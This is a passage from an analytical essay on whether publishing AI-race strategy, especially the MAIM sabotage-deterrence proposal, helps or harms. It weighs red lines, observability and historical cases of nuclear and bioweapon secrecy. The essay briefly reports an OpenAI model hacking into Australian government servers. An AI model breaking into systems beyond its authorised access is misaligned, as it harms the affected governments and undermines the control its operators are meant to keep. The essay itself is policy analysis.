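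The danger depends partly on what rivals already know. Hendrycks and Khoja say Americans should assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American analysts do. But Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage and saw the competition as gradual and partly about putting AI to use. The Chinese documents that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke examined are consistent with this. Mazarr relies on reports of what Chinese experts think, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja offer an assumption for cautious planning.

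The benefit and the hazard of publishing MAIM are hard to separate. If Chinese analysts had already worked out its logic, the paper gave them little that could help or deter them, though it might still have influenced other readers, such as officials in Washington who had never thought about an attack on an American AI project. If the logic was new to the analysts, the paper could have both helped and deterred them.

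The broad categories of sabotage are mainly an attention hazard, since they were not new in 2025. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *TIME* that countries should be willing to use military force to enforce a moratorium on frontier AI. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States and China also have cyber forces whose job includes preparing to disrupt rivals.

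Deterrence does need rivals to share some understanding of these categories. In MAIM, a minor act of interference is partly a warning, and the target has to recognize it as one rather than as the start of a war. But governments can explain what their warnings mean in private talks.

Publishing exact sabotage methods is both a data hazard and an enemy hazard, because it could help an attacker and could help a target repair the weakness on which the threat depends. Deterrence requires a rival to believe that its project would fail, but the rival doesn't need to know how. Publishing exactly when a government would and would not use each method could also create a commitment hazard by removing uncertainty that makes a threat more credible.

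Vague disclosure can also provoke competitors to spend money defending against a capability they only partly understand, according to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect that a state racing for superintelligence under threat of sabotage would have to divert resources from research to protection. Provoking such spending might be a clear gain for a state disclosing an ordinary weapon, but under MAIM the protection could work, and the threat of sabotage would then no longer deter.

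Deterrence by sabotage does not require a think tank to publish anything. The rival's leaders need to know about a threat, and only a government can make it credible. A public paper is more useful for persuading people at home. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once experts grasp the stakes, states will find it easy to convince other countries and their own citizens that disrupting a rival's bid for dominance is justified. Convincing citizens requires a public argument, but that argument could be made without describing methods of sabotage.

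### Describing sabotage and recommending it

Much of "Superintelligence Strategy" reads as a description. It says that states are already approaching a situation in which none dares to grab a monopoly on power, because rivals would respond with sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* made the same argument to a general audience in conditional terms, saying that the United States "might resort to" threats and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney found it unclear whether MAIM was a claim about what states will do or about what they should do.

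Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, the American research institute, took MAIM as a recommendation and called its threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They also argued that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. In their view, governments would be tempted to attack on poor intelligence even if nobody had named the danger, and a plan with an escalation ladder and inspections would make such attacks less likely.

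This is a good defence of predicting that states will consider sabotage, but a weaker one of the rest of the reply. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disrupting a large, fully autonomous recursion in a rival state "would clearly be warranted", and that norms should become more accepting of sabotage in self-preservation. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, promoted the paper by calling on policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Recommending a threat is different from recommending an attack, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, but the threat works only if the government making it appears willing to attack.

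In an online discussion, one early reader praised the paper for its "surprising candor and clarity", particularly its open discussion of conventional military escalation, which people in AI policy tended to avoid. But the same reader complained that, like "Situational Awareness", it argued that what its authors wanted was both inevitable and good, which looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

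The passage on norms in the later reply fits that complaint. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will adapt to strategic realities, and ask readers to imagine how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. If officials come to accept sabotage partly because respected authors predicted they would, the prediction will have been partly self-fulfilling. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that deterrence is supposed to change expectations. Whether the change is harmful then depends on whether MAIM would be stable.

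The prophecy could also fulfill itself by changing what Chinese officials believe about AI. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into separate claims, the first being that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything comparable. He stresses that the danger to China depends on the size of the gap, so China has much less to fear if it stays close behind. A Chinese official who doesn't expect disempowerment has little reason to sabotage an American project, but American writing about MAIM could convince that official to expect it, which would create a reason to sabotage and perhaps also to race.

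### Red lines that outsiders can't see

A red line is the point at which a state would carry out its threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against a checklist drawn from research on deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, the other side must be able to detect when the rival crosses it, and both must understand where it is. The threat must also be credible, the threatened harm must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must respond to such harms and gains. Publicity helps communicate the line but does little to meet the other conditions.

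The clearest red line in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, because a foreign government might not be able to detect a recursion and react in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. Even if they are right, a rival may never find a single step that justifies an attack, because developers approach full automation in small steps. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances a little at a time.

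AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related objection that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report support this, because a foreign intelligence service would have to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research without the access that METR had.

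The proposed solution is to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over a red line that it cannot monitor until the inspections begin. The state could avoid this by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects, but that would be much wider coercion.

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They say American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out where the limit is. They accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and want governments to start with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks. The nuclear example supports ambiguity about how destructive an attack must be. It is less helpful when the forbidden activity is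 hard to detect, because a country would notice a devastating attack on its own infrastructure but might miss an intelligence recursion abroad.

The high value of superintelligence also makes the threat of sabotage harder to sustain. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, would lose 5 if a rival sabotaged its project, and gets 0 if it doesn't try. It will try unless it thinks sabotage has more than about a 95 percent chance of success. If published details help the government repair weaknesses and reduce that chance to 80 percent, trying has an expected value of 20 − 4 = 16. If the chance stays at 80 percent, the rival would have to raise the loss from 5 to more than 25 to deter the government again, for example by threatening to attack things unrelated to AI.

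These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two published objections fit together. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that halting an AI programme costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. In the example, this brings the loss close to 0, so only near-certain sabotage would deter. Abecassis argues that sabotage would only delay a determined state, which pushes the deterring state to threaten broader punishment and raises the risk of escalation. In tabletop exercises he observed, both sides used covert sabotage, which slowed AI development but never halted it, though he calls this a limited sample. He also admits that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looks favourable on paper.

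Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a rival completely, because the threat might steer the rival away from the riskiest methods. This aim is more defensible than preventing superintelligence altogether, but the rival must know which methods would provoke sabotage, which makes communicating and monitoring red lines even more important.

### A reason to hide

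MAIM depends on AI projects remaining visible and vulnerable, but a government that takes the threat seriously has an obvious reason to hide its projects and protect them from sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either country could destroy the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons.

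Mazarr later proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that an attack could not succeed. He argues that this is closer to how nuclear deterrence worked, since neither superpower could expect to win by striking first. He is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total control. If recursive self-improvement produced it within months, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep.

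Hendrycks and Khoja treat extreme protection of AI projects as a sign of hostile intent, at least when a state also refuses inspections and negotiations after repeated warnings. But a state might protect its projects because it plans to dominate others or because it has read that others plan to sabotage them, and the two could look alike from outside. Publishing the case for MAIM gives every state the defensive reason, which makes protection a less reliable sign of hostile intent. A state could show that its protection was defensive by still accepting inspections, provided they did not reveal how to get past that protection.

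### Have governments taken up the idea?

Mazarr, writing after the September 2025 reply, saw little sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. In April 2025, Abecassis had already asked why no state seemed to be using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. If states are as strongly drawn towards sabotage as MAIM's proponents believe, its apparent absence casts some doubt on their claim that MAIM is already taking shape. The proponents could answer that no project was yet close enough to superintelligence.

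Covert preparations would be difficult for outsiders to detect, and Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence and cyber agencies would make them routinely. But preparations cannot deter a rival that does not know about them, as with the secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Even extensive secret planning would therefore not mean that states had adopted MAIM as a form of deterrence.

Some American strategists have recommended preparing for attacks instead of relying on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Another RAND strategy, which Clark (2026) summarized in September in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States learn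 more about foreign AI and computing power and build technology to verify possible agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja also want better verification. RAND is a research institute, so its proposals do not show what the government decided to do.

In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

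On the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert used the incident to argue that AI could start a war nobody wanted. An essay published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly warns that governments may struggle to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack.

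A government that has read about MAIM and then suffers an unexplained failure in its AI project may suspect a rival and retaliate, even if the cause was a software error. This is a problem for the claim that MAIM can work without anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. The Tsinghua essay recommends keeping channels open for talks about AI safety. Governments could use the same channels to explain accidents and warn each other about red lines, without publishing a list of ways to sabotage AI.

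## What happened when earlier strategic knowledge was published or withheld?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows for certain which American papers on AI its officials have read, or how they responded. Older cases are easier to judge because archives have opened, participants have written memoirs, and a journalist bought a computer that had apparently belonged to al-Qaeda. Four older cases are relevant to strategy papers: the attempt to keep nuclear fission research quiet in 1939 and 1940, the American government's 1945 book about the atomic bomb, al-Qaeda's reading of Western warnings about biological weapons, and the American government's decision to tell the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons.

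### The fission papers

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs his response from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

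The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the danger more plausible, but only if a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was one of the few able to find out. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls suggesting that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons existed. He promised to cable if anyone agreed on firm steps. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi did not mention secrecy but said he was working on fission, so the French learned that they had a competitor. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

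Fermi thought this left nothing to keep secret. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the Americans could safely stay silent even if Joliot kept publishing. They could read Joliot's results but he couldn't read theirs, so he would eventually have to stop publishing too.

At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its work, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*,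 who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. Joliot replied in his final cable, on 7 April, that his opinion was "to publish now".

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history of the bomb, Smyth wrote that Joliot refused, apparently because one letter had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and expected other laboratories to break the agreement. His team needed to publish first to win funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that circulating manuscripts could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press release had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had announced the same discovery. As far as the French could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. The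 French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction seem easier than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two others wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

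This is good evidence that publishing a technical result can start a government programme, but weaker evidence that secrecy would have prevented one. The Columbia group had found the neutrons independently within weeks, and other physicists would presumably have followed. But Columbia was the only other laboratory doing a similar experiment, so an agreement not to publish might have gained a useful delay in the last months before the war.

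### What secrecy achieved in 1940

The second attempt at secrecy went better. By early 1940 Szilard was withholding his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and that spring he asked Fermi to keep his findings on carbon secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to comply.

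German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption later that year and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Soviet, French and British scientists overlooked carbon too. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the German project had other weaknesses. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists weren't serious. A correct figure for carbon would have changed Heisenberg's request only if it had also made him want to build more.

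Secrecy also depended on authors recognizing that their work could help build a bomb. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. He did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to hold the paper back. A few weeks later two Berkeley physicists published an experiment showing the first step of the same process, because they had not connected it with fission. The publication drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists decided which to withhold, and Breit offered those authors eventual publication with the original date and public thanks. Within a few weeks the physicists had closed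 off American fission research to outsiders without government help.

### The silence that Flerov noticed

In the popular version of what followed, the absence of publications revealed the project. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, came across some foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

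Flerov did make this inference, and he was right. But he was already campaigning for the Soviet Union to resume its nuclear research, which the German invasion had interrupted. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he had argued for it at a seminar in Kazan during his military training. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British and American bomb projects, reviewed Holloway's history for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that the missing articles made Flerov more determined, and that it is unclear whether the April 1942 letter alone would have made a difference.

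Stalin's government had much better evidence than a gap in the journals. By October 1941 a spy in London had passed on the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Holloway says Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. On 28 September 1942, after further intelligence had arrived about German work, Stalin signed an order to investigate a uranium bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret reports with turning the Kremlin towards a bomb. The Wilson Center's summary of Kurchatov, in *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria*, also gives some credit to Stalin's scientists. Flerov's letter may therefore have helped, but he did not start the programme on his own. The programme stayed small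 until Hiroshima. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

Soviet physicists had already learned a good deal before the journals stopped publishing work on fission. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military work on atomic energy and based its case on recent research papers, most of them foreign. Peierls had wondered whether to publish his method for calculating the critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction, but he went ahead. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms, but they had not published this result when Germany invaded.

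The censorship kept Fermi's carbon measurement out of the journals, but an attentive reader could notice that papers were missing. Flerov could work out from their absence that a project existed, but not what it had discovered.

### The Smyth Report

A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released about 1,000 copies of an official account of how it had developed the bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. In the preface, Smyth acknowledges that secrecy affected the account's details and general emphasis.

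The historian Alex Wellerstein describes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog how the army chose what to leave out. Civilian scientists wanted the public to have the facts, while the military wanted to set limits on what anyone could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was willing to reveal which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought newspaper readers could easily learn that much, but he tried to protect the details. In Bostrom's terms, he was guarding against data hazards and accepting an idea hazard. Critics at the time argued that he should have protected the outline instead, because anyone could use it as a guide and discover the details along the way.

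The Soviet Union translated the book carefully. A state railway publisher in Moscow issued the Russian edition, *Atomnaya energiya dlya voennykh tselei*, in 1946, and in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared it with the two American versions. The army's August 1945 printing included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products interfere with the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. That sentence was cut from the Princeton University Press edition that September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the sentence word for word.

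Kramish concluded that a Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail. Wellerstein concludes that people pay more attention to a secret when they notice an attempt to keep it. Both may be right, but one of Wellerstein's readers checked other copies and found the deleted sentence in the 1945 British edition. A translator working from that edition would not have needed to compare American printings or notice the deletion. The case proves only that the deletion failed, which is unsurprising because copies of the first printing were already in circulation.

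It is harder to say how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet bomb project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report appeared. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing Holloway, says Fuchs handed over the method of detonation and a sketch of the bomb with important dimensions. That is much more than Groves would have allowed in print. Peierls still thought that public information, including the report, helped Soviet scientists choose among approaches.

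The report was easier to trust than stolen documents because it was an official American book, and anyone could read it. Soviet designers had to check everything Fuchs said because they could not be sure he was reliable, and in the early years the project's scientific director could not show his colleagues the intelligence from Britain. Alexander Solzhenitsyn spent two nights with a copy of the report in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners. Historians have not measured how much time the book saved, and it probably mattered less than Hiroshima, which had already proved that a bomb would work.

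The Soviet Union lacked uranium as well as knowledge, and in August 1945 it didn't know where to find enough. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme.

### Al-Qaeda and the "easily available materials"

Ayman al-Zawahiri's 1999 message seems to be unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because in it an adversary privately explained where he got an idea. Its provenance is also fairly good. The Combating Terrorism Center says that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul after the American invasion. The seller said they had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief.

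Zawahiri wrote to Atif on 15 April 1999, after reading most of a book about chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda's enemies had drawn its attention to the weapons "by repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply with easily available materials". He listed journal articles and other books to obtain, and recommended hiring a specialist. The two men started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

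The warning he had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

Zawahiri's message is poor evidence that American officials gave al-Qaeda the ambition to kill on a huge scale, though it is better evidence that they helped steer an existing search towards one kind of weapon. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on such weapons to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, dated its interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese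 cult Aum Shinrikyo. Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague that the weapons were worth having, and the enemy's fear was a convenient argument, which is another reason not to take the message too literally.

A Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. An American commission later judged al-Qaeda's programme more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed, but nobody has shown that it produced a usable weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, had acquired only a harmless vaccine strain.

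The warnings had thus exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make. This probably made the weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda without helping it make them. An accurate warning that emphasized how often well-funded groups had failed might have been less tempting. An essay about AI that exaggerates how cheaply a laggard could catch up has the same fault, although a state that pursued the idea would have more money than al-Qaeda's $4,000.

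### Telling Moscow about the locks

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to learn about its nuclear locks, whereas in the other three cases someone feared that a rival would learn too much. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described them publicly at an arms control conference in Michigan. Sharing the idea served American interests, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that would destroy the United States.

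McNaughton revealed the idea of the locks and the reasons for them to the Soviet Union, but kept the engineering secret. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals, argues that how they can share it depends on how complex it is. An official can explain a coded lock in a speech, but more sophisticated devices require engineers from both countries to work together. That work may reveal how the weapons are built, so it requires much more trust.

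The speech's benefit is harder to establish than its motive. Soviet leaders already kept tight control over their warheads and had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers, so they might have developed locks without hearing about the American ones. Still, the speech did the United States little harm, because an enemy who knows that a weapon has a lock still does not know how to open it.

### From bombs and germs to AI strategy

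Fermi's carbon measurement is the best precedent for withholding information, but few strategy papers contain anything like it. It was a single number that was hard to measure, and German scientists got it wrong. By contrast, physicists in several countries independently worked out that a bomb might be possible. The argument that AI could provide a decisive advantage is more like that realization, since a capable analyst can reconstruct it from public facts. Precise descriptions of a data centre's weak points, or of a training method that saves computing power, are more like the carbon measurement.

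Breit's censorship also worked under conditions that AI strategists lack. He had to persuade a small number of journal editors and people at laboratories, most of whom knew one another and felt they were practically at war. Anyone can post an essay about AI, and many of those who might do so disagree about whether the danger is real.

Flerov's inference applies to AI companies more than to individual analysts, because he noticed that a whole field had stopped publishing. If several laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one line of research, a foreign specialist could draw the same conclusion. A think tank that quietly shelves one paper would not leave such a gap, but one that publishes a paper with an obviously missing chapter might.

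Al-Qaeda shows that a small group can adopt a dangerous idea without the means to use it. The most likely foreign readers of AI strategy are governments that have laboratories and money, as the Soviet Union did. But governments can also be slow to act on what they read. Moscow had the MAUD report, one of the most valuable strategic documents of the war, for almost a year before Stalin ordered even a small project.

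In all three nuclear cases, the rival's experts were already interested in the subject before the disclosure, but their governments were not always interested. The French paper of April 1939 had such an effect because it gave German physicists something to take to the War Office. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China's leaders have not made superintelligence a national target, while several Chinese companies would like to build it, an American publication could similarly help those companies persuade their government. It would probably need to be more than an essay. The French paper reported an experiment that other physicists could repeat, whereas an official can dismiss a foreign essay about the coming struggle for dominance as propaganda.

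The locks are a good precedent for publishing methods that prevent accidents or unauthorised use, where each side is safer if the other adopts them. They are a weaker precedent for publishing an assessment of who is winning. They also provide little evidence about the shared understanding of each other's intentions that rivals may need as well.

None of these episodes tests the most common kind of claim in AI race writing, that a rival is determined to win. The closest precedent is the missile race of the late 1950s, when Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missile production helped persuade Americans that they were behind.

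## What is the case for open strategic debate?

Supporters of open debate want outsiders to be able to correct mistakes like the US Air Force's inflated estimate of Soviet missiles, which outsiders couldn't challenge because it was private. Khrushchev's boasts about the missiles were public, so anybody could question them. Supporters also argue that secrecy weakens the institutions that rely on it, that rivals can agree on limits more easily if they know each other's reasoning, and that citizens should be able to judge choices that put them at risk.

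### Correcting mistakes

When American authors wrote that China was racing to superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could compare the claim with Chinese policy and publish their findings. China specialists could not check the pitch Sam Altman made privately to American intelligence officials in 2017. At least one official saw through it, but a more credulous audience might have funded a response.

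"The Weapon of Openness" (Kantrowitz, 1989) argues that some mistakes need outsiders to correct them. People can fix what Kantrowitz calls ordinary errors without embarrassing anybody powerful. Cherished errors are harder to remove because powerful people want to keep them for money, politics or prestige, so correcting them takes a fight. In open science, that fight happens in journals and at meetings, but inside a secret project it is usually political, and the side with more influence wins.

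Many mistaken beliefs about AI strategy can persist because they benefit the people who hold them. A belief that the rival is about to win can bring a ministry a larger budget or a company lighter regulation, and events may not disprove it for years. Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities. Forecasts of how a rival would use a decisive advantage get even less feedback, because no AI developer has ever had such an advantage.

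Publication can also improve a proposal. Public criticism of MAIM's red lines, for example, drew a concession from Hendrycks and Khoja.

A correction often reaches fewer people than the original claim. One reader of "Situational Awareness" had second thoughts after finding a rebuttal, but others may never find one, since a careful account of Chinese industrial policy is less exciting than a prediction that superintelligence is imminent. Suppose an essay persuades 300 officials of something false, and a rebuttal later changes the minds of 60. That leaves 240 officials misinformed, whereas a secret memo making the same claim might have misled only 15. But the memo could do more harm if those 15 set policy, because outsiders wouldn't know there was a claim to rebut.

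Publication is most useful for correcting claims that powerful people already believe in private, and least useful for making a sensational new claim with little evidence, because that would create an error that others then have to correct.

Publicity can also discourage people from disagreeing. Bostrom cites Meade and Stasavage's 2008 study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. This supports private meetings more than private conclusions, because a government can publish its analysis without revealing who said what. Private documents, like those the researcher Wei Dai has seen, may also attract franker criticism, but only from the people who receive them.

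### Does secrecy weaken the country that relies on it?

Kantrowitz took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who said that a democracy's best weapon should be openness. Kantrowitz defines openness as public access to the information needed to make public decisions. He accepts that adversaries also benefit from it, but thinks a democracy gains more. His argument covers military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, not wartime surprise or the positions of submarines, which he is willing to keep secret.

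He argues that a large technical advance requires people to propose unexpected ideas and find out which ones are wrong. An inventor with a new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, and secrecy prevents this. Secrecy also gives a programme's officials a personal reason to see publication as a threat to national security, because they gain status through access to deeper secrets, whereas scientists gain it by publishing.

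In 1982 President Reagan ordered officials not to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency, mistakes or embarrassment. Kantrowitz reads this list as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts. He thinks corruption spreads slowly, as people see colleagues abuse secrecy and get away with it. New organisations can keep secrets for a while without much damage because their members still have the habits of open institutions. That would explain why the Manhattan Project worked so well.

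Kantrowitz proposes funding unclassified research by people who have no access to the secret programme. His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The plan could fail if the Soviets launched decoys that the defence could not tell from real warheads. Kantrowitz would keep decoy designs secret but have outsiders study the underlying science in public, so that voters could judge whether the defence was likely to work.

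Kantrowitz found support for openness in an objection to it. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), opposed open research on codes by a handful of mathematicians because it might reveal to other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could discover what other countries' best secret efforts had missed, they might also discover what the NSA had missed. Public studies of how to protect or disable AI projects have the same two effects. If think-tank analysts publish a serious weakness in American data centres, they inform both the government, whose own experts may have overlooked it, and everyone else.

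In *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Will Bradshaw finds Kantrowitz's argument persuasive but notes that it has few examples and even fewer sources. Private companies also develop products in secret, and they don't seem to fail in the way Kantrowitz expects secret government projects to.

Gregory Lewis, lead author of the earlier work on hazards in biotechnology, was more sceptical in the discussion that followed. He agreed that secrecy has costs but saw little evidence that they inevitably grow. The NSA, defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency had worked in secret for decades, and they did not appear dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA had probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before anyone published it. That example is a problem for Kantrowitz's argument because the NSA was founded in 1952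 and was not improvised during a war.

If the harms of secrecy stay roughly constant, a government can weigh them against the benefits case by case. If they grow, it should avoid secrecy except in emergencies. Bradshaw agreed that whether the harms grow was probably the main uncertainty, and Lewis argued that those who say they do should have to prove it. But Bradshaw had also pointed out that proof would be hard to find, because the gains from secrecy come early and are easy to see, while any decline is gradual and the people responsible can hide it.

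Kantrowitz is more convincing about insiders' motives than about the military results. An AI company that wants lighter regulation, or an agency that wants a larger budget, may describe a foreign threat using evidence that nobody else can examine. That is a good reason for independent public analysis, even if secret laboratories work well.

### Letting a rival understand the reasoning

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which argued that the United States and its potential enemies shared military interests. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) lists their aims as avoiding a war that neither side wanted, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war came anyway. They also hoped the two sides could cooperate to prevent false alarms and misunderstandings.

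This was a bold claim at the time. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that Americans who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked seeming soft on communism. Schelling and Halperin were most concerned with the shared interest in removing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage could push two peaceful governments into war.

Suppose a government values peace at 0, a war that it starts at −50 and a war that its rival starts at −100. It prefers peace, but striking first looks better than waiting if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If it protects its missiles well enough to raise the value of a war that its rival starts to −60, it will wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 83 percent likely. Its rival is therefore safer when those missiles are harder to destroy. A rival that does not know this reasoning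 could easily mistake the protection for preparation to attack.

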